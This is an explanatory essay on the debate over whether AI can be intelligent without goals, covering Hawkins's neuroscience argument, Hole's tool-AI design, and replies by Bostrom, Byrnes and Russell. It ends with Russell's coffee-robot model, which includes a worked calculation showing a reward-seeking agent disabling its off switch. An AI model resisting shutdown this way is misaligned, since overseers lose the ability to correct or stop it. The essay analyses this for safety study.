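# Can machine intelligence be built without goals or drives? The argument from neuroscience and the replies to it

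## What the neocortex does, and what counts as a goal or a drive

Neuroscientists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers both ask whether a machine can be intelligent without goals or drives. The best-known argument that it can comes from Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the research company Numenta. He argues that intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world, that human motives come from parts of the brain other than those that learn the model, and that a machine with only the modelling part would threaten no one. Some critics who work in alignment, the field that tries to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its designers and users intend, accept much of his account of the brain but disagree with his conclusions about the machine. The dispute involves a little anatomy and a few everyday words, especially "goal" and "drive", that writers use in different senses.

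### The parts of the brain

The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, about 2.5 millimetres thick and, if smoothed out, about the size of a large dinner napkin. Neuroscientists think it builds an internal model of the world and that perception, language, reasoning and planning depend on it. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives its share of the human brain as 75 to 84 per cent, depending on the study. The share is 70 to 73 per cent in chimpanzees and 20 to 48 per cent in small mammals such as shrews and mice.

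The subcortical structures lie beneath the cortex. Hawkins calls everything outside the neocortex the "old brain". The hypothalamus, a small region near the base of the brain, adjusts hunger, thirst and sexual desire. *Behavioral change*, a paper on the neurobiology of behaviour, describes it as the hub of the body's automatic responses. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, controls breathing and heartbeat and links the hypothalamus to the nerves behind the "fight or flight" response.

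The basal ganglia, clusters of neurons deep in the brain, help to select actions and support goal-directed behaviour. *Subcortical Contribution to the Role of the Basal Ganglia in Action Selection* (Coizet and Ambroggi, 2024) describes this view as widely accepted. An animal needs a way to choose between conflicting actions because hunger may push it towards a food patch while fear pushes it away, and it cannot move in both directions at once. *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* presents the basal ganglia as a central switch that settles these conflicts. Their basic design has changed little since the ancestors of lampreys and mammals diverged some 500 million years ago. In mammals, signals also loop from the cortex through the basal ganglia and back, so the two do not work in isolation.

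Dopamine is a chemical messenger that neurons in the midbrain, the upper part of the brainstem, release into the basal ganglia and elsewhere. Many neuroscientists think it carries a teaching signal about reward.

### Learning by prediction and learning by reward

A system that learns by prediction predicts its next input, compares the prediction with the actual input, and changes itself to reduce the difference. Kermani Nejad, Anastasiades and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised predictive learning accounts for cortical layer-specificity*, built a computer model of the neocortex that works this way. The model receives a patch of stripes and a cue indicating whether the stripes will turn 18 degrees clockwise, 18 degrees anticlockwise, or not at all. One layer of simulated neurons predicts the next patch, while a deeper layer receives the real one. The error is half the squared difference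 between the two, and training adjusts the connections to reduce it. After training, a simple decoder could read the coming orientation from the predicting layer with 93 per cent accuracy.

That calculation doesn't rank one orientation above another. But the model still needs a well-chosen quantity to minimise. If it minimised only the prediction error, both layers could settle on the same constant output and eliminate the error without learning anything, so the researchers also required the deeper layer to reconstruct its own input. The work is a theory of how cortex might learn. Its learning rule matches some measured changes in real synapses, which is encouraging but well short of proof.

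Engineers train language models in a similar way, but on words instead of stripes. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of text. Post-training then shapes how it behaves, often through reward.

Learning by reward goes back to Edward Thorndike's experiments with cats in puzzle boxes. A cat tries one thing and another until something opens the box, and on later occasions it repeats whatever worked. Computer scientists turned the idea into reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a reward signal. In the most influential version, temporal difference learning, the system keeps an estimate of the "value" of each situation, meaning all the reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. It learns from this error:

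error = reward now + γ × (value of the next situation) − (value of the present one)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts future rewards. For example, suppose a light always comes on before an animal gets a drop of juice worth 1. Ignoring the discount, the error at the first drop is +1 because the animal didn't expect it. Once the animal has learned the pattern, the error is +1 when the light comes on unexpectedly and 0 when the expected juice arrives. If the juice fails to come, the error is −1.

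Midbrain dopamine neurons behave much like this. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons they recorded in macaques followed the pattern (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*). By then, the same learning rule had trained a backgammon program to master level, and it later trained a chess program.

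The two kinds of learning are harder to separate in animals than in the equations. Experiments since the 1930s have shown that animals learn associations between neutral events, and pick up facts during free exploration that guide them later, with no direct reward. This supports Hawkins's view, since it suggests that a brain can keep modelling the world without being rewarded for it. But those animals still had working drives, and something made them explore. Dopamine may also be involved in both kinds of learning. Dudhabhate and Costa report that some experiments find it involved in learning without any reinforcement, and they describe a proposal that it signals errors in predicting many features of the world besides value.

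A machine that learns only by reward does not have that freedom. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works from neuroscience, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that learns by reward and plans ahead. He writes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) that MuZero would produce random outputs forever if its programmers fixed the reward at zero.

### Drives, goals and objectives

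A *drive* is a built-in source of motivation, such as hunger or fear, that makes some outcomes count as better than others. The psychologist Clark Hull thought of it as the force that powers behaviour. Kurt Lewin thought of it as an uncomfortable tension that fixes attention on a target (*Humans have a basic physical and psychological need to move the body*). A *goal* is an outcome that a system selects its actions to bring about. It can be built in, assigned or learned. An *objective* is the quantity that a training process or a planner works to increase or reduce. An *agent* chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal, whereas a *tool AI* answers questions or gives advice and lets people act on it.

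Most of these terms apply to a hungry rat. It has a drive (hunger), a goal (the food behind the door) and perhaps a learned goal (the lever that opens the door), and it acts over many steps. In *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) distinguish deficit, need and motivation in hungry mice. They define the deficit as a function of the distance between the body's set point and its present state. Need is the deficit plus the changes the animal can foresee. Once food is within reach, need accumulates into motivation, and the animal acts when motivation crosses a threshold.

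The researchers recorded two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus of fasted mice. One group tracked need, and its activity began to fall when a mouse set off towards the food, before it had eaten anything, and rose when the food became inaccessible. The other group tracked motivation, and its activity rose during the approach and did not change when the mouse lost access. The experiments used only about four to six mice per group, and in the simpler tests an inverted need signal explained the second group's activity about as well as motivation did. A longer sequence of events separated the two explanations. On this evidence, even a drive as basic as hunger has one part that registers a lack and another that pushes the animal to act on it.

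A thermostat shares the first part of that design. It measures the difference between a set point and the current temperature, and it switches the heating on when the gap grows too large. Whether it has a goal depends on what one takes "selects" to require. It has two actions, a fixed rule and no world model, and it has no alternative to try if the boiler breaks. Few people would say it has a drive, although its calculation resembles the one behind hunger. Byrnes likewise asks whether a sorting algorithm is "motivated" to sort numbers or merely sorts them, but declines to answer.

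A chess program has a goal in a fuller sense. It compares possible moves by where they lead and picks the one that most improves its chance of winning. It also has an objective, which is the score its search is designed to raise, and during a game it meets the definition of an agent. But it has nothing like hunger or fear, so a system can have a goal without a drive. Much of the later argument depends on that possibility.

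Language models are hard to classify. Pretraining has an objective, to reduce the error in predicting the next word, but it does not follow that the finished model has that goal, or any goal. A model that only answers questions is a tool AI, but the same model becomes an agent with an assigned goal when it runs step after step with software that lets it act on a task. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) listed large language models among "non-autonomous systems with limited capacity" and kept the word "agentic" for partially or fully autonomous systems with a broad range of abilities. Companies now run language models as software agents, so this distinction fits two uses of one model better than two kinds of machine.

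Writers also use "drive" in different senses. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro used "basic drives" to mean tendencies that will appear in advanced AI unless someone counteracts them. These are instrumental goals, which a system pursues only because they help it reach something else. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, objects that the word suggests a felt urge of the kind people sometimes resist, and notes that nobody has a "drive" to file a tax return, however useful filing may be. When Hawkins says a machine would have no drives and Omohundro says it would, they are partly talking about different things.

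### Any goal, or none

In the same paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard version of the claim that intelligence and motivation are separate. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, an agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and be brilliant at it. Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as a very simple system without enough memory to hold a complicated goal. He also says that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and that giving a real machine a chosen goal could still be hard.

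He was arguing against the comforting idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to share human values. The thesis gives no direct support to the idea of an intelligence with no goal at all, because every point on the graph is an agent with a final goal. A pure modelling system would have a position on the intelligence axis but none on the goal axis. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, and it too covers only agents that have goals. If the thesis were stretched to count "no goal" as one more value on the goal axis, it would establish only that such a system is logically possible, while Hawkins needs one that engineers can build and that does useful work.

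Whether intelligence needs a goal also depends on how intelligence is defined. Hawkins centres his definition on the world model, so for him a system without goals can still be fully intelligent. Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning, unlike prediction, requires an end, so on his definition a system without goals could not use part of its intelligence until somebody supplied one, for example by typing in a question.

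Both camps can also appeal to David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom uses this idea to argue that knowing more need not make a machine kinder. It also supports Hawkins's view, since a system with only beliefs should do nothing. Byrnes uses Hume's related principle that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. He concludes that a cortex cut off from the hypothalamus and brainstem could build a world model and nothing else.

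### Four claims

The neuroscience argument for harmless machine intelligence packs together four claims:

1. Intelligence and motivation are different things.
2. In the brain they sit in separable parts.
3. Engineers can build a capable machine with only the modelling part.
4. Such a machine is no threat unless someone adds drives.

Claim 1 is conceptual, and hardly anyone in the debate denies it. Claim 2 is about anatomy, and "separable" can mean either that two functions are in different parts of the brain or that each keeps working when the other fails. Claim 3 requires the second, stronger meaning, but even that isn't enough, because a part that works on its own in an adult brain may have needed the rest in order to learn. Claim 3 is also partly an engineering question, which studying brains can't settle. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, is trying to build a predictor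 without goals of its own.

One can consistently accept claim 1 and reject claim 4, as Byrnes does. He places the sources of human motivation in the hypothalamus and brainstem, much as Hawkins does, but still thinks that a machine built on the brain's principles could be very dangerous. Bostrom worries precisely because he separates intelligence from final goals: a brilliant machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would have reasons to acquire resources and remove threats to itself. Hawkins could reply that he doesn't mean a machine like this, since somebody gave it a goal. Much of claim 4 therefore depends on whether assigning a task amounts to adding a drive, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that assigning a task is enough. Claim 4 also has support from outside Hawkins's theory. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador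 argue that AI never developed a survival instinct because it never had to evolve.

The main exchanges, by year:

- 2004: Hawkins
- 2008: Omohundro
- 2012: Bostrom
- 2019: Zador and LeCun; Russell
- 2021: Hawkins; Byrnes; Sam Harris
- 2022: Byrnes; LeCun
- 2025: Bengio
- 2026: Byrnes

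## Hawkins's case that intelligence is a map, and Hole's extension of it

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins argues for all four claims but qualifies the last two. He thinks a machine with only a world model would do no work, so engineers will have to give it some motivation. He also makes an exception for machines that can copy themselves, which he considers dangerous whether or not they are intelligent. He bases the rest of his case on a theory of how the neocortex learns.

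### Columns, reference frames and votes

The neocortex contains about 150,000 cortical columns, packed side by side. Each receives input from a small sensory area, such as part of a fingertip. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the neocortex grew by copying one circuit, the column, and that this made people smarter. Hawkins concludes that seeing, touching and speaking all use the same learning procedure on different inputs. His Thousand Brains theory is an account of that procedure.

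On this theory, every column learns models of whole objects and stores them in reference frames. A reference frame, like the grid on a town map, fixes where the parts of an object lie relative to one another. When a finger moves over a coffee cup, the column tracks the fingertip's location on the cup and records what the fingertip feels there, such as a rim at one location and a handle at another. After enough of these observations, the column can predict what the finger will touch next.

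When a prediction fails, the column corrects the model. Hawkins gave the example of a water bottle in a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Jeff Hawkins*. If the cap turned the wrong way, he would stop, look at the bottle and revise what he knew about bottles. He said that prediction is a property of any model and the means by which the model improves, not its goal.

A single column receives input from only a small part of an object. If a fingertip is on a smooth curve, the object might be a cup, a bowl or a lamp. Columns therefore exchange their guesses over long-range connections until they reach a consensus, which Hawkins calls voting. He uses this to explain why a bottle seems to stay still although the eyes move about three times a second and send the brain a new image each time. Activity in single columns changes with each movement, but the result of the vote stays the same,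 and people are aware only of the result. Knowledge of the bottle is spread over thousands of models, which gives the theory its name.

Hawkins thinks the same machinery handles ideas. Concepts such as democracy, or the steps of a proof, also have locations in a reference frame. Thinking means mentally moving from one location to the next and recalling what the brain has stored at each. Someone with a new idea to share can imagine writing a book, recording a podcast or telling a neighbour, and predict how each would turn out before doing any of them.

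Hawkins says he reached the theory partly by deduction, and that it is a framework with many details missing. His argument about motives doesn't depend on all of it. Even if columns turned out to store knowledge in some other format, the neocortex could still learn a model without supplying motives.

### Why a map has no motives

A system with a richer model of the world is more intelligent by Hawkins's definition. He compares such a model to a map, which can show a traveller how to reach a town and what lies on the way but has no desire to go there, however detailed it is. He says the same of the neocortex. A larger or more accurate model adds knowledge of what would happen without adding a preference among outcomes.

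The map analogy separates knowledge from motivation, which normally come together in people. Someone who knows how tigers hunt will usually fear them too, but a machine that learns the same facts need not care about being eaten.

A paper map is a weak comparison for what Hawkins thinks the neocortex does, because it doesn't survey the town or search for the shortest road. On his theory, the neocortex learns by moving the senses around and then uses what it has learned to plan. A satellite navigation system is a closer comparison. It has no wish to travel either, which fits Hawkins's argument, but it does nothing useful until someone enters a destination. It then needs some measure, such as minutes or miles, to choose between roads.

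A system that learns by moving also needs a rule for choosing where to move next. Hawkins's example of the bottle suggests that a failed prediction can guide this choice by drawing attention to the place where the model is wrong. This is much less of a motive than hunger, but the system still chooses its movements to improve its model, so improving the model could count as a goal.

On his podcast, Lex Fridman suggested to Hawkins that people learn to want to live, an idea he took from the anthropologist Ernest Becker, and that a sense of mortality might help any system get things done. Hawkins replied that the desire to live is built into DNA. He said an artificial neocortex would think "I understand the world" but would not conclude that it cares to live. In his view, it might even be conscious and still want nothing. Richard Dawkins, who wrote the foreword to Hawkins's book, notes that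 Hawkins therefore doesn't think switching off a conscious machine of this kind would be murder, though Dawkins expects others to dispute that.

### Food, tigers and Mars robots

Hawkins uses an invented conversation to explain how motives reach the neocortex. The old brain says it is hungry. The neocortex calmly reports that it knows two places where there was food before, one reached by following a river and the other by crossing an open field where some tigers live. The old brain associates tigers with danger, so at the word "tiger" it releases chemicals that raise the heart rate. It may also release chemicals throughout the neocortex that in effect order the neocortex to drop whatever it was just thinking.

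The story gives each part a clear job, but it is hard to explain why the neocortex mentions the tigers and not the colour of the grass. To choose the tigers, it must already hold some record of what matters to the animal's survival. A brain could build up such a record from the old brain's earlier reactions, but then the old brain's preferences have left a trace in the model, and the neocortex of an experienced animal is no longer a neutral map. An engineer who trained an artificial neocortex from scratch could avoid this only by keeping all such reactions out of the training. Byrnes asks what an engineer would put in the old brain's place to judge the plans.

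Hawkins certainly doesn't want engineers to leave that place empty. He writes that an intelligent machine needs a few things that the old brain provides, starting with basic movements. A drone that delivers emergency supplies should have stable flight and landing built in, so that its intelligent part can work out which areas need help most. The machine also needs safeguards. And it needs goals and motivations, because nobody would want to send construction robots to Mars and find them lying in the sun all day charging their batteries. (Strictly speaking, a robot without any motivation wouldn't charge its batteries either. The lazy robots have a goal, just not the one their builders wanted.)

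Hawkins holds that intelligence does not produce goals, and that designers must therefore build separate mechanisms for them and will decide what the goals are. This is narrower than the claim that useful machines can do without goals.

The last of these is the least secure, since Hawkins allows that a machine could learn its goals, much as people learn from their culture what counts as a successful life. Designers who let a robot learn its goals choose the learning mechanism and some of the experience, but they don't write the goals. He also expects that a robot might spend years in the equivalent of a school, and that its makers could then copy its learned connections into a dozen identical robots. Any goals it had learned would presumably be copied too.

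### Two improbabilities

The fear that a machine will pursue a harmful goal and resist all attempts to stop it is called goal misalignment. Hawkins illustrates it with Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop, and with the stock example of a machine that turns all the Earth's resources into paper clips. He replies that such a disaster requires two improbable things. The machine must accept its first order but ignore every later one, and it must be able to seize enough resources to defeat all human efforts to stop it. Because both are required, his reply holds if he is right that either one is improbable.

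On the first, he asks why anyone would design such a machine. He compares it to building a self-driving car that takes a destination and then refuses all requests to stop or go elsewhere, after locking the doors and disconnecting the steering wheel, the brake pedal and the power button. At a Numenta research meeting about Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, he used himself as an example, saying that he might pursue something aggressively but would say OK if someone asked him to stop.

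This reply assumes that machines obey by default and defy orders only if someone builds that in. That is true of a car, whose steering and brakes work whatever the navigation system's goal. It is less obviously true of a machine that plans, which might foresee a later order and plan around it. Hawkins's remark about himself doesn't settle the matter, because his willingness to stop when asked may come from the social motives he wants to leave out of machines.

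On the second improbability, Hawkins writes that a machine would need control of most of the world's communications, production and transport, which a rogue car couldn't get. A machine could also use blackmail if people put it in charge of nuclear weapons or most of the internet. But societies already guard against giving one person that much power, for instance by requiring several people to agree before anyone can launch a nuclear missile, and Hawkins thinks we should be similarly careful with machines. This is sensible advice, but it has nothing to do with the neocortex. It would apply equally to a machine with the drives of a tyrant, and it works only as long as people follow it.

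The built-in safeguards are a third line of defence. Hawkins mentions Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first two of which forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them. He grants that Asimov wrote the laws for fiction and that they won't suit every machine. His practical example is his own car, which follows his directions until it detects an obstacle ahead, then overrides him and brakes.

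The example shows that a machine can override its user for good reasons without having any purposes of its own. But preventing "harm to a human being" is a much harder problem than the one the car's engineers faced. A sensor can detect an obstacle in the road, whereas harm covers everything from a broken leg to bad financial advice, and a safeguard against it would need much of the understanding built into the world model.

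### Speed, copying and self-replication

Hawkins also rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever cleverer machines until people can no longer follow what they do. Silicon circuits might run a million times faster than neurons, he says, but most knowledge comes from dealing with the physical world, which doesn't speed up. Astronomers had to build a new kind of telescope and collect data for years to learn how common planets are around other stars, and no amount of thinking would have replaced the observations. Running a chip factory likewise takes years of practice. He allows exceptions, mainly mathematics, where a machine could do some of the work a million times faster than people.

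Hawkins also argues that no machine could surpass people at everything, because the world keeps changing and no person or machine can be everywhere and do everything. He wrote in 2021 that most of AI's successes were on problems that stay the same, such as Go. That description is no longer fair, since language models now work as agents on unfamiliar software. His own book also contains a reply to the rest of his argument. It describes machines whose sensors could be spread over the whole Earth, and machines that pass on years of schooling in a single copying operation. A thousand copies could work in different places and pool what they learn. The limits Hawkins describes would slow such a group down but wouldn't stop it.

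Slowness also has no bearing on a machine's goals. It gives people time to notice a mistake, which is valuable, but Hawkins still needs the map argument to show that the mistake won't be a hostile goal.

Hawkins applies that argument to critics' point that Indigenous peoples also felt secure until invaders with better technology arrived. He agrees that some machines will be smarter, faster and more capable than people. But he says the invaders acted from greed and a desire for fame and dominance, which he traces to the old brain, and that technology only helped them. He adds that the invaders' diseases killed more people than the invaders did directly. The viruses and bacteria did this just by multiplying, without any intelligence.

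This is why he makes his exception for self-replication. He asks people to keep replication, motivation and intelligence separate when they discuss risk, and considers intelligence the most benign of the three. Anything that copies itself is dangerous, whether it is a biological virus that could wipe out humanity or a computer virus that could bring down the internet. Replication also makes evolution possible, and evolution produced drives. He advised on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people never create a self-replicating system.

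Fridman objected that factories are becoming more automated, and that one that built useful robots by itself would be very profitable. Hawkins answered that society already has to regulate profitable things that could do great harm. He also doubted that anyone could build a factory that mines its own materials, finds its own energy and makes more factories, at least in the next hundred years. He said that a factory isn't really self-replicating if people have to help at any stage.

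That estimate concerns robots made of metal. To replicate, a machine whose mind is software needs only another computer and permission, or some other way, to copy itself there. Hawkins considers the ability to copy a trained machine one of its great practical advantages over a brain, and he names computer viruses as self-replicators. His exception could therefore cover ordinary AI systems if they had a reason to copy themselves and access to other computers. He would reply that they won't have a reason unless people go to great lengths to supply one.

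### Where Harris and Fridman pressed him

The writer and podcast host Sam Harris interviewed Hawkins in July 2021. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a newsletter post about the conversation, Harris's main worry was complexity. People will build machines that compute so much faster than they do that even the programmers won't understand what is going on inside, and there must then be countless ways to stumble into danger despite everyone's best efforts. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities.)

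Hawkins accepted that there were risks but denied that they threatened humanity's existence. He told Harris that people who think otherwise don't understand what intelligence is, and confuse it with how humans have treated animals and each other. An intelligent machine, in his view, would be more like a smart computer. People could put bad things into it, just as they could make bad cars, "but we don't do that." He also said he worries about the question a lot and doesn't want to do something stupid.

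The newsletter objects that people always say such things about themselves until norms change. That is a fair worry about misuse, but neither it nor Hawkins's answer quite addresses Harris's point. Harris was asking about accidents in a machine nobody fully understands, and its builders' good intentions don't rule those out.

Hawkins returned to the exchange on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that when Harris used the word "intuition", he thought he had found the source of their disagreement. In his view, people who lack an account of intelligence imagine a machine with human or animal drives, whereas he was talking about a mechanism that he was building and understood, "or at least well enough". He argued that he can say what an artificial neocortex could and couldn't do, just as he can say that a computer will never decide to add another register (a small store for numbers inside the processor)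 to itself, whatever software it runs.

Fridman replied that engineers understood perfectly well how social media recommendation systems worked, but still couldn't foresee what would happen to societies when millions of people used them. Hawkins agreed that nobody can predict how a technology will be used, noting that computers turned out to be good for making viruses. But he distinguished outcomes that are hard to predict from outcomes that can't happen unless someone deliberately works to cause them, and put machines with their own purposes in the second group.

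The register example supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws from it. A computer can't change its circuits, but it can run almost any program, including ones its designer would have objected to. If goals in a learning machine were like registers, the design would determine whether it had any. But if they are more like programs, the design determines only what the machine could learn, and finding out whether it has goals requires examining what it did learn. Hawkins's theory describes a learning procedure, and he says its details are unfinished, so it can't yet rule out that goals are like programs.

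Hawkins's interest in machines that outlast people makes the issue more pressing. The Trajectory's undated interview *Jeff Hawkins* is about building an AGI that would preserve knowledge and outlast humanity. Such a machine would have to keep itself running with nobody to repair it, so its builders would need to give it something close to a goal of survival.

### Hole's argument, step by step

Hawkins says that the neocortex creates no goals on its own, but he supports this mainly with the analogy of the map. Kjell Hole, a computer scientist who has written about the Thousand Brains theory with Numenta's Subutai Ahmad, thought that the claim still needed a full argument. He offered one in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2024:

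1. Emotions originate outside the neocortex.
2. The neocortex needs emotions to create goals.
3. So a neocortex isolated from the rest of the brain creates no goals.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it covers only the creation of new goals. A neocortex that had already acquired goals might keep them once isolated.

Hole relies for the first premise on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven basic emotions in mammals: seeking, lust, rage, fear, panic, care and play. Researchers can produce them by electrically stimulating deep parts of the brain. All mammals seem to share these emotions, while the neocortex varies greatly between species, so Hole infers that the emotions evolved before the neocortex had fully developed. He says the neocortex can restrain them but doesn't start them.

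This is reasonable evidence for the basic emotions, but it fits shame, contempt and compassion less well. Hole says these grow out of the basic seven and that the brain learns them by reflecting on repeated experience. If the neocortex does this reflecting, then it helps to make some of the emotions that are supposed to reach it from outside.

Hole admits that the support for his second premise is indirect. He argues that animals can't reach their bodily goals without emotions to make them act, which suggests that emotions create the goals too. He also cites Antonio Damasio's patients, whose brain damage left their intellect largely intact but dulled their emotions and badly impaired their decision-making. But both points concern reaching goals or choosing between them, so they don't show that emotions create goals.

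Hole then gives examples from virtual reality. A spectator wearing a headset watches a climber cross an overhang without ropes, and feels fascination and dread. A gamer fights for survival in an immersive game and feels elation. Both want to continue, but after they break off and calm down in a virtual meditation space, they no longer do. Another person starts a virtual roller-coaster ride intending to enjoy it to the end, but begins to feel sick and takes off the headset halfway. Hole concludes that emotions can sustain goals, remove them and create new ones.

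Hole calls these experiments, but he reports no participants or measurements, so they are better read as thought experiments. The nausea case is persuasive on a limited point, since most people would accept that feeling sick can produce a wish to stop. The meditation cases are less clear, because the spectator and the gamer leave the exciting scene as well as calming down, and either change could explain why the desire fades. Hole also doesn't say where they got the goal of breaking off while they still wanted to continue.

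All these people have whole brains, so the examples can show at most that some emotions are *sufficient* for a goal, while the second premise is that emotions are *necessary*. Hole sees the difference and argues separately for necessity. He says one can prove that every goal requires an emotion by proving the equivalent statement that without emotions there are no goals. He supports that statement with the Thousand Brains theory: columns build reference frames, reference frames are like maps, and maps have no goals.

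But the second premise, which was supposed to help prove Hawkins's original claim that an isolated neocortex has no goals, rests mainly on that same claim. The argument is useful in making this dependence visible. It will persuade readers who already accept the map analogy, but it gives others little reason to change their minds.

One way to rescue the premise is to define emotion broadly. Hole describes basic emotions as demands on the brain to do work that satisfies bodily needs, and says that an artificial neocortex must receive "signals akin to emotions" before it can choose between options. If any signal that ranks options counts as an emotion, then goals need emotions almost by definition. But then the score inside a chess program counts too, and leaving out the hypothalamus no longer guarantees that a machine lacks what it needs to have goals.

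### A tool with two goals

Hole proposes a tool AI built around an artificial neocortex, with no counterpart to the hypothalamus, the amygdala (a structure involved in fear) or the other emotional parts of the brain. He says the design excludes everything below the neocortex, but his description of the column's circuit includes the thalamus, a structure in the centre of the brain through which nearly all sensory information passes. So a designer has to decide which subcortical parts to copy rather than leaving them all out.

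Hole gives the tool two permanent goals, to learn about the world and to answer users' questions, and places the machinery for them inside the tool but outside its artificial neocortex. A young tool controls its own sensors and moving parts, plays to discover its surroundings, and learns from human teachers over many years. It becomes an expert in one field, such as medicine or law. People evaluate its answers and supervise any actions they decide to take based on them. The tool has no access to the world's factories or transport.

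Since there is far more to learn than any machine has time for, the tool also needs curiosity. Hole suggests a novelty detector that keeps statistical counts of everything the tool has sensed and done. A second mechanism measures how much the tool's predictions are improving, so that it doesn't get stuck on something it can't learn. A third stops the tool's work on a question after a set time.

These additions restore much of what the argument removed. A built-in mechanism that ranks new, learnable experiences above familiar ones is a drive. It resembles the first emotion on Panksepp's list, seeking, through which Hole says motivation operates. A young tool that moves about and chooses what to learn next, over many steps, is also an agent by the usual definition. The drive is mild and the setting is supervised, but Hole says that tools learn continuously, so the curiosity would presumably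 remain once the tool is in use.

He replies to the worry that these goals will lead to others. An agent that plans creates sub-goals, and because almost every plan fails if someone switches the agent off, "stay alive" recurs until it becomes permanent. His tool would also work in steps, but he describes their results as places it passes through in a reference frame. The tool doesn't set them in advance, so they aren't sub-goals and don't last. This distinction is real for some kinds of thinking, such as following a chain of associations to an answer. It is harder to apply to planning an experiment, where the tool must decide early on that it will need a certain measurement and then arrange the other steps to get it. That step can influence what the tool does even if it lasts only as long as the task.

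Hole considers giving the tool emotional signals for choices it can't make without emotions, but decides against this because nobody understands the subcortical brain well enough and the signals might lead to undesirable goals. Instead, the tool relies on its users' emotions by asking what they prefer whenever it is in doubt. This could work well for large decisions, such as whether a patient would rather have a longer life or a more comfortable one. But an inquiry of any length involves thousands of small choices about what to read, test or drop. If an artificial neocortex can't choose between options unaided, the tool will have to ask at nearly every turn, and nobody would use it for long. If it can make the small choices alone, it must have its own way of ranking outcomes.

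Much of the safety in Hole's design comes from its restrictions. A machine that stops when its time is up, works in a single field and leaves people to act on its advice would be safer than a free agent even if its artificial neocortex had goals. Hole seems to want this extra protection, because he allows that tools may learn "unintentional" goals from their teachers and that testing may not catch them all. He recommends that experts keep probing tools already in use, with malicious questions and deliberately altered data, since a tool tested in isolation behaves differently. These are good precautions, but they guard against goals that nobody installed forming in the learning part of the machine, which was supposed to be unable to form them.

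## The argument from evolution, and Russell's reply that any task is enough

Hawkins argues from the anatomy of the brain that intelligence does not produce motives. In September 2019, Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun reached a similar conclusion from evolution in their *Scientific American* essay "Don't Fear the Terminator". LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, posted a link to the essay on Facebook, where he then worked. Stuart Russell replied in the comments that a machine does not need a survival instinct to resist shutdown, because any task will give it a reason to.

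### Horns, elephants and testosterone

Intelligence, like horns, claws or flight, is an adaptation that can help an animal survive, but it doesn't create a wish to dominate. Films such as *2001* and *The Terminator* have led audiences to expect that a clever enough computer will fight to stay alive and then take over. Zador and LeCun think this idea seems natural because intelligence helped our often violent primate ancestors gain rank and leave offspring, so people tend to conflate intelligence with dominance.

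On their account, natural selection built instincts to survive and reproduce into the nervous systems of even the simplest animals. AI systems never went through that process, so a machine can be intelligent without caring whether it survives, and can serve whatever goals people give it.

They support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance, though males occasionally fight over them. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

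The comparison is informal, but it makes a fair case that intelligence can exist without a desire for rank. It is much less useful on the question of survival. An elephant with no wish to lead the herd still runs from danger. Every animal in the comparison has a survival instinct, so none of them can show how an intelligent creature without one would behave.

The argument from evolution also has a gap when applied to machines. Even if selection gave animals a tendency to preserve themselves, it doesn't follow that only selection can produce one. Engineers gave aircraft wings, for example, though birds got theirs through evolution.

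Zador and LeCun also define intelligence differently from Hawkins, as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. Their machine therefore has a goal from the start, supplied by people. They claim that it won't develop an interest in its own survival besides that goal, and Russell attacked this claim.

### The coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a forum post, preserves the Facebook thread. A commenter named Elliot Olds began with the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. He wrote that it would resist being shut down because that would interfere with making money.

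Russell then reduced the argument to a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves from state to state, chooses actions and collects rewards. In his model, the agent is a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Under the best policy, the robot presses the button, although nobody has built in hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

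A milder version with numbers shows how this works. Suppose the coffee is worth 1, the person switches the robot off with probability 0.1, and the robot can disable its own off switch at a cost of 0.01. Then the two policies are worth:

leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90

disable the switch: 1 − 0.01 = 0.99

A robot that picks the higher number disables the switch. Staying on matters in this calculation only because a robot that is off cannot deliver coffee, which makes survival an instrumental goal.

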